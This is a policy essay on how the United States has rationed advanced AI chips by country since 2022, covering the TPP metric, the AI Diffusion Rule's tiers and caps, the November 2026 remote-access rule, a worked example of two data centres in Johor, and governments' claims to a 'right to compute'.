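# The right to compute as a sovereignty claim, and whether advanced AI chips can be rationed by country

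## How the United States came to ration AI chips by country

Compute is the processing power that companies and laboratories use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most of it comes from data centres containing thousands of specialised chips, the most powerful of which depend on American technology for their design or manufacture. Since October 2022 the United States has used that dependence to decide which countries may buy advanced AI chips and on what terms. The controls first targeted China, but by December 2026 they covered buyers in dozens of countries, including some, such as Brazil and Malaysia, that are under no American arms embargo.

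Many governments argue that every state is owed access to compute, on grounds of equality, economic development or sovereignty (a state's authority over its own affairs). Other people defend the US chip controls as the only practical way to limit dangerous uses of AI, or criticize them for helping Chinese chipmakers. These arguments depend on what the rules require and of whom, which much commentary gets wrong. For example, no one ever had to comply with the best-known set of country quotas.

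### Why so few firms supply the chips

Training an AI model consists mostly of multiplying and adding very large grids of numbers. An ordinary processor can do this, but slowly. The chips that the US semiconductor industry's trade association calls AI accelerators (SIA, 2025) have processing logic suited to this work and do thousands of the calculations at once. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of them. Its American rival AMD designs others, and Google designs its own.

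Nvidia and AMD design their chips but have them made by TSMC, a Taiwanese company whose factories produce nearly all of the world's leading AI chips. TSMC buys its most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns, from a single Dutch firm, ASML. The fast memory that sits beside the processor comes largely from South Korea. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, notes that advanced production relies on a handful of suppliers in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, sometimes for one production step. A newcomer would have to buy or reinvent everything these suppliers provide, and a single leading-edge factory costs tens of billions of dollars.

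Ordinary export controls apply to goods leaving a country, but the foreign direct product rule also lets the United States control chips that a Taiwanese company makes in Taiwan and ships to Malaysia. Under the rule, a foreign-made item is subject to the US Export Administration Regulations if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is itself such a product. The regulations also specify which destinations or recipients trigger the rule for each type of controlled item.

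Nvidia's H100, which later became the standard unit for counting compute, shows how widely the regulations apply. Engineers design such chips with software from American firms, and TSMC makes them with machines that include several from American makers. Either fact is enough to make the chip "subject to" the regulations, and American law then treats its sale from Taipei to Kuala Lumpur much as it would treat a sale from San Francisco.

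The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, rations chips by requiring sellers to get a licence before selling to certain destinations or buyers, or for certain uses. Other sales of chips covered by the regulations need no licence. TSMC complies because it could otherwise lose the American tools, software and customers on which its leading-edge business depends. The Commerce Department had already shown this leverage in 2020, when it used an expanded version of the rule to cut the Chinese telecoms company Huawei off from TSMC.

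### Counting compute

To control chips by their power, BIS needed a measure that a company could not dodge by renaming a product. Its measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip works on. A typical AI chip handles about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so a raw count would make the same chip look twice as fast at 8 bits. Multiplying by the bit length mostly removes this difference. Where the results still differ, the highest one counts. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. BIS also requires the figure for "dense" arithmetic, without the shortcut of skipping zeros that doubles the headline speeds in Nvidia's marketing.

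Nvidia's specification for the main data-centre version of the H100 works out at about 1,979 trillion dense operations per second at 8 bits, which gives

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP.

At 16 bits, the H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second, which gives almost the same TPP. Dividing any TPP figure in the rules by 15,832, the H100's TPP, converts it into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same compute.

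TPP is a crude unit because it leaves out memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100, even though its larger and faster memory makes it noticeably better at running big models. A limit written in TPP also permits fewer chips each time the hardware improves. Nvidia's B200, from the next generation, has roughly 36,000 TPP, more than two H100s combined.

### From China to some forty more countries

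BIS issued the original controls, which targeted China, on 7 October 2022. According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), they covered advanced computing chips, computers containing them and certain equipment for making semiconductors, along with some activities of American citizens and companies abroad. A chip needed a licence if it had both a processing score of 4,800 or more, on what later became the TPP scale, and a connection to other chips running at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

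The second test was easy to design around. Nvidia made versions of its chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, with slower connections but much the same processing power. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and judged chips on TPP and performance density, so that a buyer could not assemble many small chips into a large one. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes the changes as closing loopholes while keeping the strict licensing for China.

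The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to some forty more countries, including the Gulf states, mostly because BIS thought chips might be sent on from there to China. This was the start of rationing by country, as opposed to an embargo on one rival. The rule applied the requirement to companies as well as places. From 17 November 2023, a seller needed a licence to supply any firm that had its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the list of states under a US arms embargo. This applied wherever the firm took delivery, so a Chinese company could not avoid the control by opening a subsidiary in Johor.

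BIS tightened the controls further in December 2024. It added two more foreign direct product rules aimed at chipmaking and put 140 organisations on the Entity List, its register of foreign parties that need special permission to receive American technology. The stated aim, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, was to impair China's ability to produce advanced semiconductors itself.

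### The AI Diffusion Rule

In the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Until then, sellers of advanced chips needed a licence only for listed destinations and buyers. The new rule would require a licence for every country outside the United States, with exemptions easier to get for buyers in some countries than in others.

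Exemptions depended on which of three tiers a country was in. The top tier was the United States and 18 close allies, including Japan, the United Kingdom, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, whose companies could buy chips for use at home practically without limit. The bottom tier was the arms-embargoed countries and Macau, where BIS would refuse sales by default. The remaining countries, roughly 150 of them, were in the middle tier, including India, Brazil, Malaysia, Israel and Switzerland. The European Union was split, with France in the top tier and Poland in the middle.

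Each middle-tier country had a cap of 790 million TPP for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. In H100s that is

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900,

hence the "50,000 chips" of most press accounts. The cap was flat. India, with 1.4 billion people, had the same allowance as Malta. A government that signed an agreement with Washington, aligning its export controls and technology security with American ones, could double the figure to about 100,000.

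A small-order exception let a single buyer take up to 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence and without counting against the country cap. BIS intended this for universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses. Large cloud companies had a separate channel. A firm from the United States or an allied country could apply to become a "universal validated end user", which let it build abroad without using up the host country's cap, provided it met security standards and placed no more than 7 per cent of its worldwide AI compute in any one middle-tier country. A firm from a middle-tier country could apply for a national version of the status, which had a much higher ceiling than the country cap but required separate approval for each country. The rule also introduced the first export control on AI model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model, covering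 the most powerful models whose developers keep the weights private.

A cluster of 50,000 H100s could have trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, in about twelve days. This figure relies on outside estimates that the training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and assumes the chips run at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, a typical rate. The cap therefore still allowed countries to build AI, but it blocked local ownership of the largest data centres at a time when American companies were planning sites several times the size of such a cluster.

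BIS never enforced the rule. It took effect in January 2025, but as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains, exporters did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and that BIS would not enforce it in the meantime. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the decision came amid protests from industry and American partners. No country's chip purchases were ever limited by a cap, so accounts that describe Poland or India as having been subject to one are wrong.

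The text nevertheless stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. Its worldwide licence requirement had absorbed the older, narrower ones, so it was unclear whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia still needed a licence while BIS was not enforcing the new requirement. Some firms may have concluded that it did not. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports questions about whether Chinese AI companies had obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, through overseas units in this way. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), left the 2023 requirement in full force regardless of where the buyer was. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* advises exporters that a customer's address in Singapore, the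 United Arab Emirates or Malaysia does not settle whether a sale needs a licence.

### H200s for China

Meanwhile the administration had loosened controls on China, the country the whole system was meant to restrict. Under a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026, BIS stopped refusing licences by default for a class of chips bound for China and Macau and began to judge applications case by case. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* names the H200 among the eligible hardware. Eligible chips must have a TPP below 21,000 and fall under a limit on memory speed, which includes the H200, with a TPP of 15,832, but excludes the B200.

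BIS (2026) attaches heavy conditions to these licences. A seller's total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50 per cent of what it ships for use in the United States. A company that sells 200,000 H200s at home could therefore seek licences for 100,000 to China, twice what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed India over three years. The seller must also certify that the exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them. An independent laboratory must check each shipment before it leaves the United States. The buyer must screen its own customers so that prohibited parties cannot use the chips remotely, and the applicant must list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

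Because the chips must be tested in the United States, those made in Taiwan have to enter the country before they can go on to China. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the new policy arrived alongside higher US tariffs on semiconductors at the same performance thresholds. Licensing sales to China thus became a source of revenue as well as a security measure. Foreign critics of the controls have noticed that this is hard to reconcile with the view that the chips are too dangerous to sell.

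### The November 2026 rule

The current regime dates from 19 November 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) came into force as an interim final rule, which binds at once while the public comments on it, in this case until 19 January 2027. Following an executive order, the rule uses "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI". According to BIS's accompanying announcement (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. The rule came days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing chips to China.

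The rule formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide licence requirement. It restores the 2023 list of restricted countries, to which BIS adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Anyone who ships advanced AI chips to these countries, or transfers such chips between parties inside them, now needs a licence. BIS cites "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", which is the movement of controlled chips from a permitted buyer to a forbidden one. Malaysia would have had a published quota under the Diffusion Rule, but the new rule sets none, so the number of chips it can have depends on each licence application.

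The Secretary of Commerce may add any country to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. India and Poland, which need no country licence today, therefore have no assurance that this will still be true next year. BIS mentions import restrictions, a lower standing in the export control system and penalties on the companies involved as responses to governments that tolerate evasion.

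In the five countries, the new requirement doesn't apply to chips going to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in the United States. The seller needs no country licence for these sales as long as it meets reporting requirements, which are monthly according to Stan. The rule therefore treats a building full of chips in Jakarta as a diversion risk worth licensing if its owner is Indonesian, but not if its owner is Microsoft. BIS can argue that it has courts, auditors and subpoenas to use against an American parent and much less to use against anyone else, but the rule still sorts owners by nationality as well as places by risk.

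The other main part of the rule covers rented compute, where BIS departed from a long-standing position. BIS concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* by the law firm Wiley Rein (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could rent one in Malaysia and use it from Shanghai. In Wiley Rein's view, the controls before November 2026 did not bar a data centre from renting out chips this way.

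The new provision is an end-use control, which requires a licence based on what a chip will be used for, or for whom, regardless of where it is sent. A seller needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the chips are going to a data centre that will supply a significant volume of compute, directly or indirectly, to a firm headquartered in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot protect itself by not asking. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 countries on the embargo list, including China, Cuba, Iran, Libya and Sudan, but describes the control as one on data centres located in those countries. Under the rule's text, the control depends on where the customer is headquartered, so it can also cover a data centre in Norway that serves a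 Chinese firm.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in aggregate. In H100s,

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758.

On the assumptions used above, 758 H100s would need more than two years to repeat GPT-4's training. One rack of Nvidia's newest system, the GB200, holds 72 processors and comes to about 2.9 million TPP, so the threshold allows only four racks. A Chinese firm can still rent enough computing power to run a sizeable service or adapt an existing model, but it cannot rent enough from a single site to train a frontier model.

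BIS anticipated that operators might split work across buildings to stay below the threshold. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold applies to "linked" data centres taken together, meaning those whose operators network them to share resources and balance workloads as one system. An operator that buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold needs a licence at that point, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of those earlier arrangements contestable.

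The data-centre control does not cover commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests videos or products, because BIS does not regard them as the same security threat. The exception is generous to large Chinese retail and social media companies, whose recommenders use a lot of compute. Operators also have to check that chips used for recommendations are not used to train language models, since the same chips can do both.

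The rule also covers chips that a country's own engineers design. Manufacturers such as TSMC must presume that an advanced chip from a designer without approved status is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise. BIS has now reduced the ways to show this when the designer is in a country subject to licensing. A Brazilian or Malaysian start-up will therefore find it harder to get its own design made, so designing chips at home is not an easy way around the licensing of foreign chips.

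### One data centre in Malaysia

If a Malaysian-owned company in Johor and an American cloud company next door each wanted a data centre with 2,000 H100s, each data centre would have a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,000 × 15,832, or about 31.7 million.

When BIS published the Diffusion Rule in January 2025, neither company needed a licence, because Malaysia was not on the 2023 list of restricted countries, neither owner was Chinese, and nothing in the new rule bound sellers before May. If BIS had enforced the rule after that, the Malaysian company's order of 2,000 H100s would have been about 300 chips too big for the small-order exception. The company could have bought 1,699 in 2025 and the other 301 in the new year, or applied for a licence. A licence would have used 4 per cent of Malaysia's national cap, for which the company would have competed with every other large buyer in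 the country. Its American neighbour would not have had to compete for the cap if its parent had become a universal validated end user. It would only have had to keep less than 7 per cent of its worldwide compute in Malaysia, and 2,000 chips would have fit within that limit for any company with at least 28,600 H100-equivalents. The big cloud providers had many times that number.

By mid-2026 both buildings are running and nobody is enforcing the caps. The guidance of 31 May applies to buyers with Chinese parent companies, so it affects neither company. If a Chinese AI developer asks to rent remote access to 1,000 of the Malaysian firm's chips, the firm can cite the position BIS took in 2009 and 2014 and sign the lease. The American company could sign the same lease. BIS had warned in May 2025, however, that renting out chips to train models for weapons or military intelligence could require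 a licence. The caps were the only rule that distinguished between the two companies, so the two are on nearly equal terms for about a year and a half.

In December 2026 the Malaysian company may keep running its 2,000 chips. It cannot buy more unless the seller first obtains a licence, and it cannot sell its chips to another Malaysian firm without one. The thousand H100s its Chinese tenant uses come to 15.8 million TPP, well over the threshold, so the company must have a licence by 17 February, cut the tenant back to about 750 chips, or show that the tenant is running only a recommender system.

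Suppliers who fear a penalty can ration chips more severely than the rule does, so a licence may not be the hardest thing for a buyer to get. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, cites a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the list. Dell and Supermicro, which build servers around Nvidia's chips, have reportedly told customers there that they cannot deliver existing orders. Banks have put loans for some related projects on hold, and operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. These are second-hand reports from the rule's first weeks, and the halt may be brief.

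The American company next door can order another 2,000 chips without a country licence, provided the seller files its reports. But the data-centre control applies to it exactly as it does to the Malaysian firm, so it would need the same licence to rent 1,000 H100s to the same Chinese developer. Its advantage is only in buying chips, which helps little for now if Nvidia's partners have stopped shipping to Malaysia altogether.

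## The claim that every country is entitled to compute

Neither the Malaysian company nor its government has any say over the American rule that determines whether the company can buy another chip. Many governments object to this kind of arrangement, and did so well before November 2026. They rarely use the phrase "right to compute", though people often describe their objection that way. In signed texts they claim a right to AI, and separately they complain that a few countries hold most of the computing power. Neither position establishes a claim on chips without further argument, and governments differ on what other countries would owe them.

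António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, made the moral case at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026. He said that penicillin took decades to reach the villages that needed it most, and that electricity took a century and is still arriving. AI could spread faster and "compress decades of development into years", according to the automatic transcript of the opening session, the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. But he said a handful of companies and countries have the computing power, data and talent behind the most advanced systems, while most nations have had no say in decisions that will shape their futures. "The longer we ...", he said, and he warned of a "sovereignty gap" as well as a development gap.

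The worry about sovereignty is mainly about dependence. If a country's hospitals and tax office run on a model in someone else's data centre, a foreign government can disrupt them by changing a regulation. In July 2025 the leaders of BRICS, a bloc of ten countries that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, issued a *Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They warned that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks, could "create new forms of technological dependence" if only a few actors had it. D'Auria reports in *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few* that Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, told the same summit that AI must not become "a privilege for a handful of countries".

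A country can use AI without owning any chips, though. The United Nations' *Bridging AI divides* (2026) transcribes a session in Geneva where El Salvador's vice-president, Félix Ulloa, said his government had an agreement with Elon Musk to use AI from his company xAI for free. As a result, every public school pupil has an AI tutor. Ulloa presented this as a success, and it may well be one, but the tutoring depends on the agreement continuing.

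A right to use AI therefore does not by itself entitle a country to compute. A right to develop AI supports that claim more clearly, because a country needs chips it can rely on to train its own models or keep sensitive records off foreign servers. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that lack of compute is the first barrier to overcome, since training courses, regulatory reform and national strategy cannot produce a large model without it. Gomes advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, so this view comes from a country that the United States now restricts.

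### Who has the compute

The latest national shares of compute that Gomes cites are from 2025 and come from the research group Epoch AI. The United States had about three-quarters of the total performance of the world's GPU clusters, which are large groups of linked AI chips. China had about 15 per cent, and all other countries together had about 10 per cent. Per person, the United States had about 20 times as much compute as China and about 140 times as much as the rest of the world.

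These shares are rough. Epoch AI could identify only a minority of the world's clusters, and companies have since built large data centres in the Gulf and Southeast Asia. Epoch AI also counted clusters by location, so an American company's data centre in Johor adds to Malaysia's share. The share of compute under American control is probably higher than the share on American soil.

A country may also have AI chips that are unsuited to training large models. In a 2024 study summarised by Gomes, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins examined public cloud regions, which are groups of data centres where customers can rent computing capacity. Only 39 countries had one, and only 30 had one that offered GPUs. China and the United States had 49 of the 101 GPU regions. The researchers put countries with chips powerful enough for training in the "Compute North", and countries with chips suited to inference, which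 means running an already trained model, in the "Compute South". The others, roughly 160 of the UN's 193 members, are in the "Compute Desert", with no GPUs to rent, though a few may have private or government clusters that the researchers did not count.

Many more countries lack compute than face US chip restrictions. Senegal's communications minister complained in Geneva of very broad disparities in connectivity, but a Senegalese company can buy H100s without a country licence. It lacks the money and electricity. A cluster of 2,000 H100s costs tens of millions of dollars, excluding the building. Guterres told the dialogue that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars in the previous year, and that public investment in AI capacity for developing countries was "a rounding error" by comparison. Export controls explain very little of the gap between the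 United States and Senegal, though they explain some of the gap between the United States and China.

The gap may close by itself, as it did with mobile phones. Gomes takes this possibility seriously, and cites Stanford's finding that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. He replies that costs have fallen most steeply for running models, while the compute for advanced training has become more concentrated. A country that rents cheap access to a foreign model also becomes dependent on a platform instead of on hardware.

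That seems right about training, but it is a less convincing argument for advanced chips. Gomes himself points out that anyone can download open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, and adapt the smaller ones on ordinary servers, so a ministry that wants a chatbot in Wolof may not need an H100. The claim to advanced chips is strongest for countries that want to train large models or run them domestically for their whole population, and few countries in the compute desert are close to doing either.

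### What other countries would owe

A government that claims a right to compute might be asking for any of three things. Under the non-obstruction version, other states must not stop it from buying, building or renting compute that it can pay for. Under the equal-treatment version, suppliers and the states that regulate them may set conditions, but these must be the same for every country. Under the provision version, those who have compute must help others get it by providing money, chips or time on their machines.

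A policy can satisfy one of these and fail the others. If the United States repealed all its chip controls, it would no longer obstruct anyone, but Senegal would still have no data centre. If it capped Japan and China at the same number of chips per person, it would treat them equally and obstruct both. If it gave Senegal 2,000 H100s and kept its embargo-based controls on China, it would provide compute without treating the two countries equally.

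For the Malaysian company in Johor, non-obstruction would end the licence requirement. Equal treatment would mean only that its American neighbour needed a licence too. Provision would probably not help it, since it can afford its own chips.

### Objections to obstruction

China has stated the non-obstruction version most bluntly. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" and disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". "Unilateral coercive measures" is a common diplomatic term for sanctions that a state imposes without the approval of the UN Security Council. China published the initiative in October 2023, the same month that BIS closed the loophole for the A800 and H800 and extended licensing to some forty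 more countries. The initiative does not mention chips or the United States, but few readers would have doubted that it was referring to US control of AI technology.

China was the main target of the controls, so it had an interest in calling them illegitimate. Its complaint can hardly be about export licensing itself, because since August 2023 it has required a licence to export gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use.

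The consultancy Trivium China's *BRICS statement on global AI governance mirrors China's initiative* (2025) notes that the two documents are similar. But the BRICS leaders objected much more mildly to obstructing other countries' AI development. They wanted "to avoid barriers to global AI development and supply chains", and left out China's references to coercive measures and exclusive groups. India and the United Arab Emirates depend heavily on American chips, which may be why the bloc settled for wording that the US government could ignore.

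Two other passages weaken the BRICS text as an argument against chip controls. Its guidelines "strictly refer" to AI outside the military domain, but the United States defends its controls mainly by pointing to military use, and an H100 can do both civilian and military work. The dialogue in Geneva also had a civilian remit, and Guterres told delegates there that "AI does not respect that line", because the same models and chips have moved onto the battlefield. The BRICS leaders also wrote that countries should promote access to AI while addressing its risks "in accordance with national policies and security considerations", which the United States could accept while still refusing export licences.

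### Equal rights and equal rules

The Chinese text is again the more pointed on equal treatment. China wrote that every country should have "equal rights" in AI, whatever its size, strength or "social system". Elsewhere in the initiative it asks for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules". The phrase "social system" rules out treating a one-party state worse than a democracy, which China suspects the United States of doing when it favours its allies.

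The BRICS leaders wrote that all countries, however rich or poor, have "the right to benefit from, develop, and use AI". This is firmer than China's statement, which said that countries "should have" the right. But the BRICS sentence addresses discrimination by wealth, and BIS sorted countries by alliance, arms embargo and the risk that chips would leak to China, none of which the sentence forbids. The American AI Diffusion Rule put Switzerland and Israel in its middle tier, though neither is poor.

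The two documents also leave open whether equality means equal shares for countries or for people. The Diffusion Rule's flat cap would have set the same limit for India and Malta, whereas a cap proportional to population would have made India's limit about 2,500 times Malta's. A population-based formula would suit China and the BRICS countries, which include the world's two most populous states, but neither document proposes one.

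The rule of November 2026 is easier to fault on these terms, because its exemption for American-owned buyers is hard to reconcile with "equal rules" on any reading. But the equal-treatment version of the claim does allow some kinds of tiers. China's own initiative recommends "tiered and category-based management" of AI based on how risky the AI is, and objects only to putting countries into tiers.

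The BRICS members had practical reasons to want a common text. Cardoso (2025), in *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI*, reports that the guidelines were to shape the bloc's position in international forums, especially in talks with the rich countries that lead in AI. The guidelines are thus a starting position for negotiations in which the members now have more at stake. At least six of the ten members (Brazil, China, Indonesia, Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates) are now subject to an American country licence requirement. Brazil and Indonesia have become subject to one since the leaders met in July 2025.

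### Claims to help

Provision is the version of the claim most likely to put chips in Senegal, but the official language on it is vaguer. The BRICS leaders emphasized cooperation "to facilitate access to AI technology and critical components" and to remove barriers to finance, especially for low- and middle-income countries. "Critical components" is the closest they came to mentioning chips, and they did not specify who should supply them, how many, or on what terms.

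China called for "assistance to developing countries". It is owed something under the other two versions of the claim, but under this one it would be among the countries that have to provide assistance, because it holds the world's second-largest stock of compute. So far it has mostly offered training and introductions. According to China Daily's *BRICS pivotal in formulating AI rules* (2026), a China-BRICS centre for AI cooperation has run 55 events to match AI companies with customers and has trained 105 senior officials from 58 countries. The state-owned newspaper quotes a researcher in Shanghai who thinks developing countries see AI as a way to depend less on developed ones for "technology, computing power and rules". The same researcher praises China's "complete AI industrial chain", but a government that adopts it may end up depending on China instead.

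The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, went furthest at Geneva. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) called for technology transfer in AI to be "mandated", which would make such help an obligation. It also called for more finance for AI infrastructure in developing countries, and for "measurable, financed, and auditable outcomes" instead of declarations. It listed compute among the gaps countries have to close, along with energy, connectivity and skills. The South Centre's members would receive most of this help and pay for little of it.

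The South Centre also wants states to treat training data as a "sovereign resource", so that developing countries control how others mine their data and share in the proceeds. This conflicts with the rest of its argument, because if a country may restrict access to data it owns, the United States could claim the same right over chips that depend on American technology. The South Centre could answer that others already use poor countries' data without paying, whereas Nvidia is paid for its chips, but that argument rests on fairness in trade rather than sovereignty.

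Guterres's own remedy was voluntary. He announced that he would soon put proposals for a Global Fund for AI to the General Assembly, and he asked member states to back it. The fund's aims would include skills, data and "affordable computing power everywhere". His speech did not mention export controls. He described an imbalance between those who can invest and those who can't, and a fund would not help a Chinese firm that can easily afford chips but lacks a licence.

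### What the United States has endorsed

The United States has endorsed one of these texts, the New Delhi Declaration from the AI Impact Summit that India held in February 2026 (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). Under the heading "Democratizing AI Resources", the participants recognise that making AI resources more affordable and accessible is critical to "enabling all countries to develop, adopt and deploy AI". They then "take note of" a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which they describe as voluntary, non-binding and "respecting national laws".

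In UN usage, taking note of a document means neither approving nor disapproving of it, so it commits a government to almost nothing. American export controls are national laws, so a country can respect both the charter and the controls. The declaration leans towards provision, since it is about affordability and access, but it creates no rights or duties.

Such a text was easy to sign. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed it. India's list has since grown to 90 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and Ukraine, plus the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. Endorsement by both Washington and Beijing was valuable to India, which hosted the summit and wants to speak for developing countries. The United States gave up nothing by signing, and an American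 company, Nvidia, sells "access to AI resources".

Brazil, Indonesia and Singapore also endorsed the declaration. Nine months later the United States, which had signed it too, imposed licensing requirements on chip exports to all three. Nothing in the declaration gave them grounds to complain.

### A right or just access

Governments talk about compute more than they used to. The words "compute" and "computing power" don't appear in China's initiative of 2023, the BRICS statement of 2025 or the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026, but they came up repeatedly five months later at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme, who introduced the session on AI divides, gave "affordable and available access to compute power" as his first example. The dialogue's co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, included computing power among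 the divides that "shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI", in the part of their summary that appears in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the summary also records calls for more investment in computing power.

Delegations from 163 countries attended the meeting, so the co-chairs' wording matters. The co-chairs described access to technology and resources as "essential", but did not call it a right or identify anyone who was withholding it. They also wrote that countries should build "capacity, not access alone", which makes chips one need among several. The text was the co-chairs' own account of where views were converging. States did not negotiate it line by line, and it does not bind them.

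Some speakers in Geneva did claim rights, but not a right to compute. UNESCO's director-general, Khaled El-Enany, told the session on divides that every people and community has a right to take part in science, including AI, and to benefit from it. He also said that every country has a right to well-prepared teachers, curricula, institutions and skills.

BRICS seems to have softened its language. In September 2025 the bloc's foreign ministers wrote of "equitable access to resources", according to SAnews' *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance*. In May 2026 they committed their countries to implementing the 2025 statement, NDTV (2026) reports, so the right to AI in that statement remains the bloc's position. But when they addressed resources directly, they called for cooperation to make them "more accessible", according to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused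 on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity*.

The BRICS leaders met again in September 2026 and adopted their own New Delhi Declaration, separate from the one in February. *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (Zhang, 2026) reports one line of it on AI, about the "immense opportunities" for growth and development. In October the parliaments of the BRICS countries repeated that line almost word for word. They added that international cooperation was important for "enhancing equitable access to AI resources", in accordance with "national priorities and applicable laws", according to *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI* (IANS, 2026). The parliaments also hoped to strengthen digital sovereignty by building "resilient national technological ecosystems", and countries that expect to build their own technology have less need to insist that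 others owe it to them.

States bring up compute more often, and more of them want help getting it, but the strongest statement of a right is still the one from July 2025, which concerns AI in general. The common view that states increasingly assert a right to compute is therefore about half true. All these texts predate the November 2026 rule, and Brazil or Indonesia may well assert a right more strongly now that the licence requirement applies to them.

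### Montana's right to compute

In American state law, the phrase "right to compute" refers to a right of people and companies rather than countries. Montana's Right to Compute Act, passed in 2025, protects their ability to own and use computing resources for lawful purposes, which it treats as part of their rights to property and free expression. To restrict that ability, the state government must show that the restriction is necessary and narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. Legislators in other states, including New Hampshire, have proposed similar measures.

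The act protects Montanans against their own government. It doesn't entitle anyone to a chip, gives foreign states no rights, and cannot override federal export law, so a company in Billings that wants to ship H100s to Jakarta needs the same licence as a company in California. It resembles the non-obstruction version of the states' claim, since both limit government interference. But the BRICS leaders also claimed that all countries have the right to "establish their own regulatory frameworks within their jurisdictions". A government with that right could decide who in its territory may run a data centre and what they may do with it, and Montana passed its act to limit that power.

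## The case for rationing and the case for selling widely

On November 15, 2026, the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, published the rule that extended chip licensing to Brazil, Malaysia and three other countries. The next day the department named 33 groups of companies whose AI products American diplomats would offer to foreign governments, according to Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. The government sees no conflict between restricting chip exports and promoting American AI abroad. When BIS announced the rule, it also committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes".

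In *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China, describes Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, and many of Washington's China hawks as supporters of tight controls. It describes Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang as an opponent.

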